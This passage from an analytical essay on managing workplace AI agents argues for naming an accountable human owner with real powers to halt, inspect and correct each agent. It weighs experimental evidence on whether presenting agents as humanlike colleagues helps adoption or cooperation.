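Wiles and colleagues' main proposal is that every AI agent should have a named person who answers for its work. Part of the reason, according to HRD, is that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, so they think somebody else has already checked it. Naming an owner makes it clear whose job it is to check the agent.

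A named owner may also have a stronger incentive to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which perfectly rational workers delegate too much and check too little, because the standards their employer judges them by don't match the costs they bear themselves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that opening a purchase order takes the manager a minute, which she values at $1, and that one packet in 1,000 contains a $36,000 error that she would find by doing so. Each check saves the firm $36 on average. If missing an error would cause her only $500 worth of trouble, each check is worth 50 cents to her, and she skips it. If she is the named owner and a missed error would cause her $2,000 worth of trouble, each check is worth $2 to her, and she does it. Both outcomes can occur without a humanlike label on the agent.

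Critics object that naming a person as responsible for an AI agent can assign blame without giving that person control. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that a name on an accountability chart does less than firms expect. *Data Governance* says that a system relying on an overloaded reviewer to carry responsibility has been "designed for blame rather than for control". The experiments partly support this objection. Participants in the drone study felt responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that people already put extra responsibility on a human who works with an AI. A named owner could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't control.

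Baum and colleagues reply that the person who sets an agent to work should answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They describe this as a duty to give reasons to other people, which is different from deserving punishment. The duty applies even if the person could not have stopped the payment when it went out.

The reply works only if the firm picks the right owner. The manager with forty packets didn't choose the agent, set its permissions or decide how many packets she would get. If the head of accounts payable made those decisions, he could have taken precautions, such as a rule comparing the two amounts, and he should explain why there wasn't one. The manager should answer only for whether she did the checks she had the time and information to do.

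A firm can use a list from Passi and Singh to test whether an agent's owner has real control over it. They say organisations should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order it to redo its work, inspect its records and contest its output before anyone relies on it. An owner who can do none of these things is held responsible for an agent they can't control. The people given these powers also need time and training, and the firm should count oversight as part of their work instead of adding it to a full workload.

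If a fault in the underlying model causes a loss that no sensible precaution would have prevented, even the right owner can do little more than explain what happened. Passi and Singh would also hold the builder partly responsible, and they advise firms to secure access to the relevant logs and a right to independent review before adopting an agent. Without those logs, the owner may be unable to explain the loss.

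### The case for humanlike agents

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing about the managers' experiment for BCG's research institute, say that leaders expect presenting agents as colleagues to make AI feel less foreign to workers, or to signal the firm's ambitions to investors and customers. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, helps leaders decide which work people should do and which machines should do. He also expects it to make the agent's contribution easier to understand and to improve adoption.

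The experiment gives this case limited support. About 58% of managers in the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the ALEX-3 description raised this share by 11 percentage points, one of its clearer effects across all managers. That could help a firm whose staff refuse to work with an agent at all. But the description didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI tools or to spend time learning to use them. In the earlier survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a tool also tended to want to adopt it, without the extra worry about job security found among managers whose leaders presented it as a teammate.

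Evidence on cooperation is similarly mixed. People often like humanlike robots better, but the meta-analysis of 78 studies found no positive effect on task performance. In the managers' experiment, 84% of the tool group were willing to give feedback or coaching to improve the drafter's work. That share was about 8 points higher when the drafts were attributed to Alex, the human employee, but less than 3 points higher when they were attributed to ALEX-3, a difference that could easily be chance. So the title did little, if anything, to make managers more willing to help improve the agent.

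Ease of use justifies some humanlike features better than others. Asking in plain English which purchase order the agent used is convenient, and it helps the manager check the agent's work as long as the answer links to the order itself. This requires ordinary language, but not a portrait, a surname or performance reviews. Explaining an agent's purpose may matter more for adoption than giving it a personality. Kathy Gersch, who runs the consulting firm Kotter, says in Smith (2026), *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame in your workplace?*, that people accept agents more readily when leaders connect the agents to specific goals and explain what part employees will play.

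The evidence doesn't quite show that firms need only drop the human name and can keep Fuller's defined roles, because ALEX-3 had both a name and a place on the organisation chart, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A firm could still try a workflow chart that reads "Invoice matching: software. Owner: head of accounts payable", so that everyone knows what the agent does and whom to ask about it. The firm could use planted errors to test whether this works better than "Heath Ledger, accounts payable".
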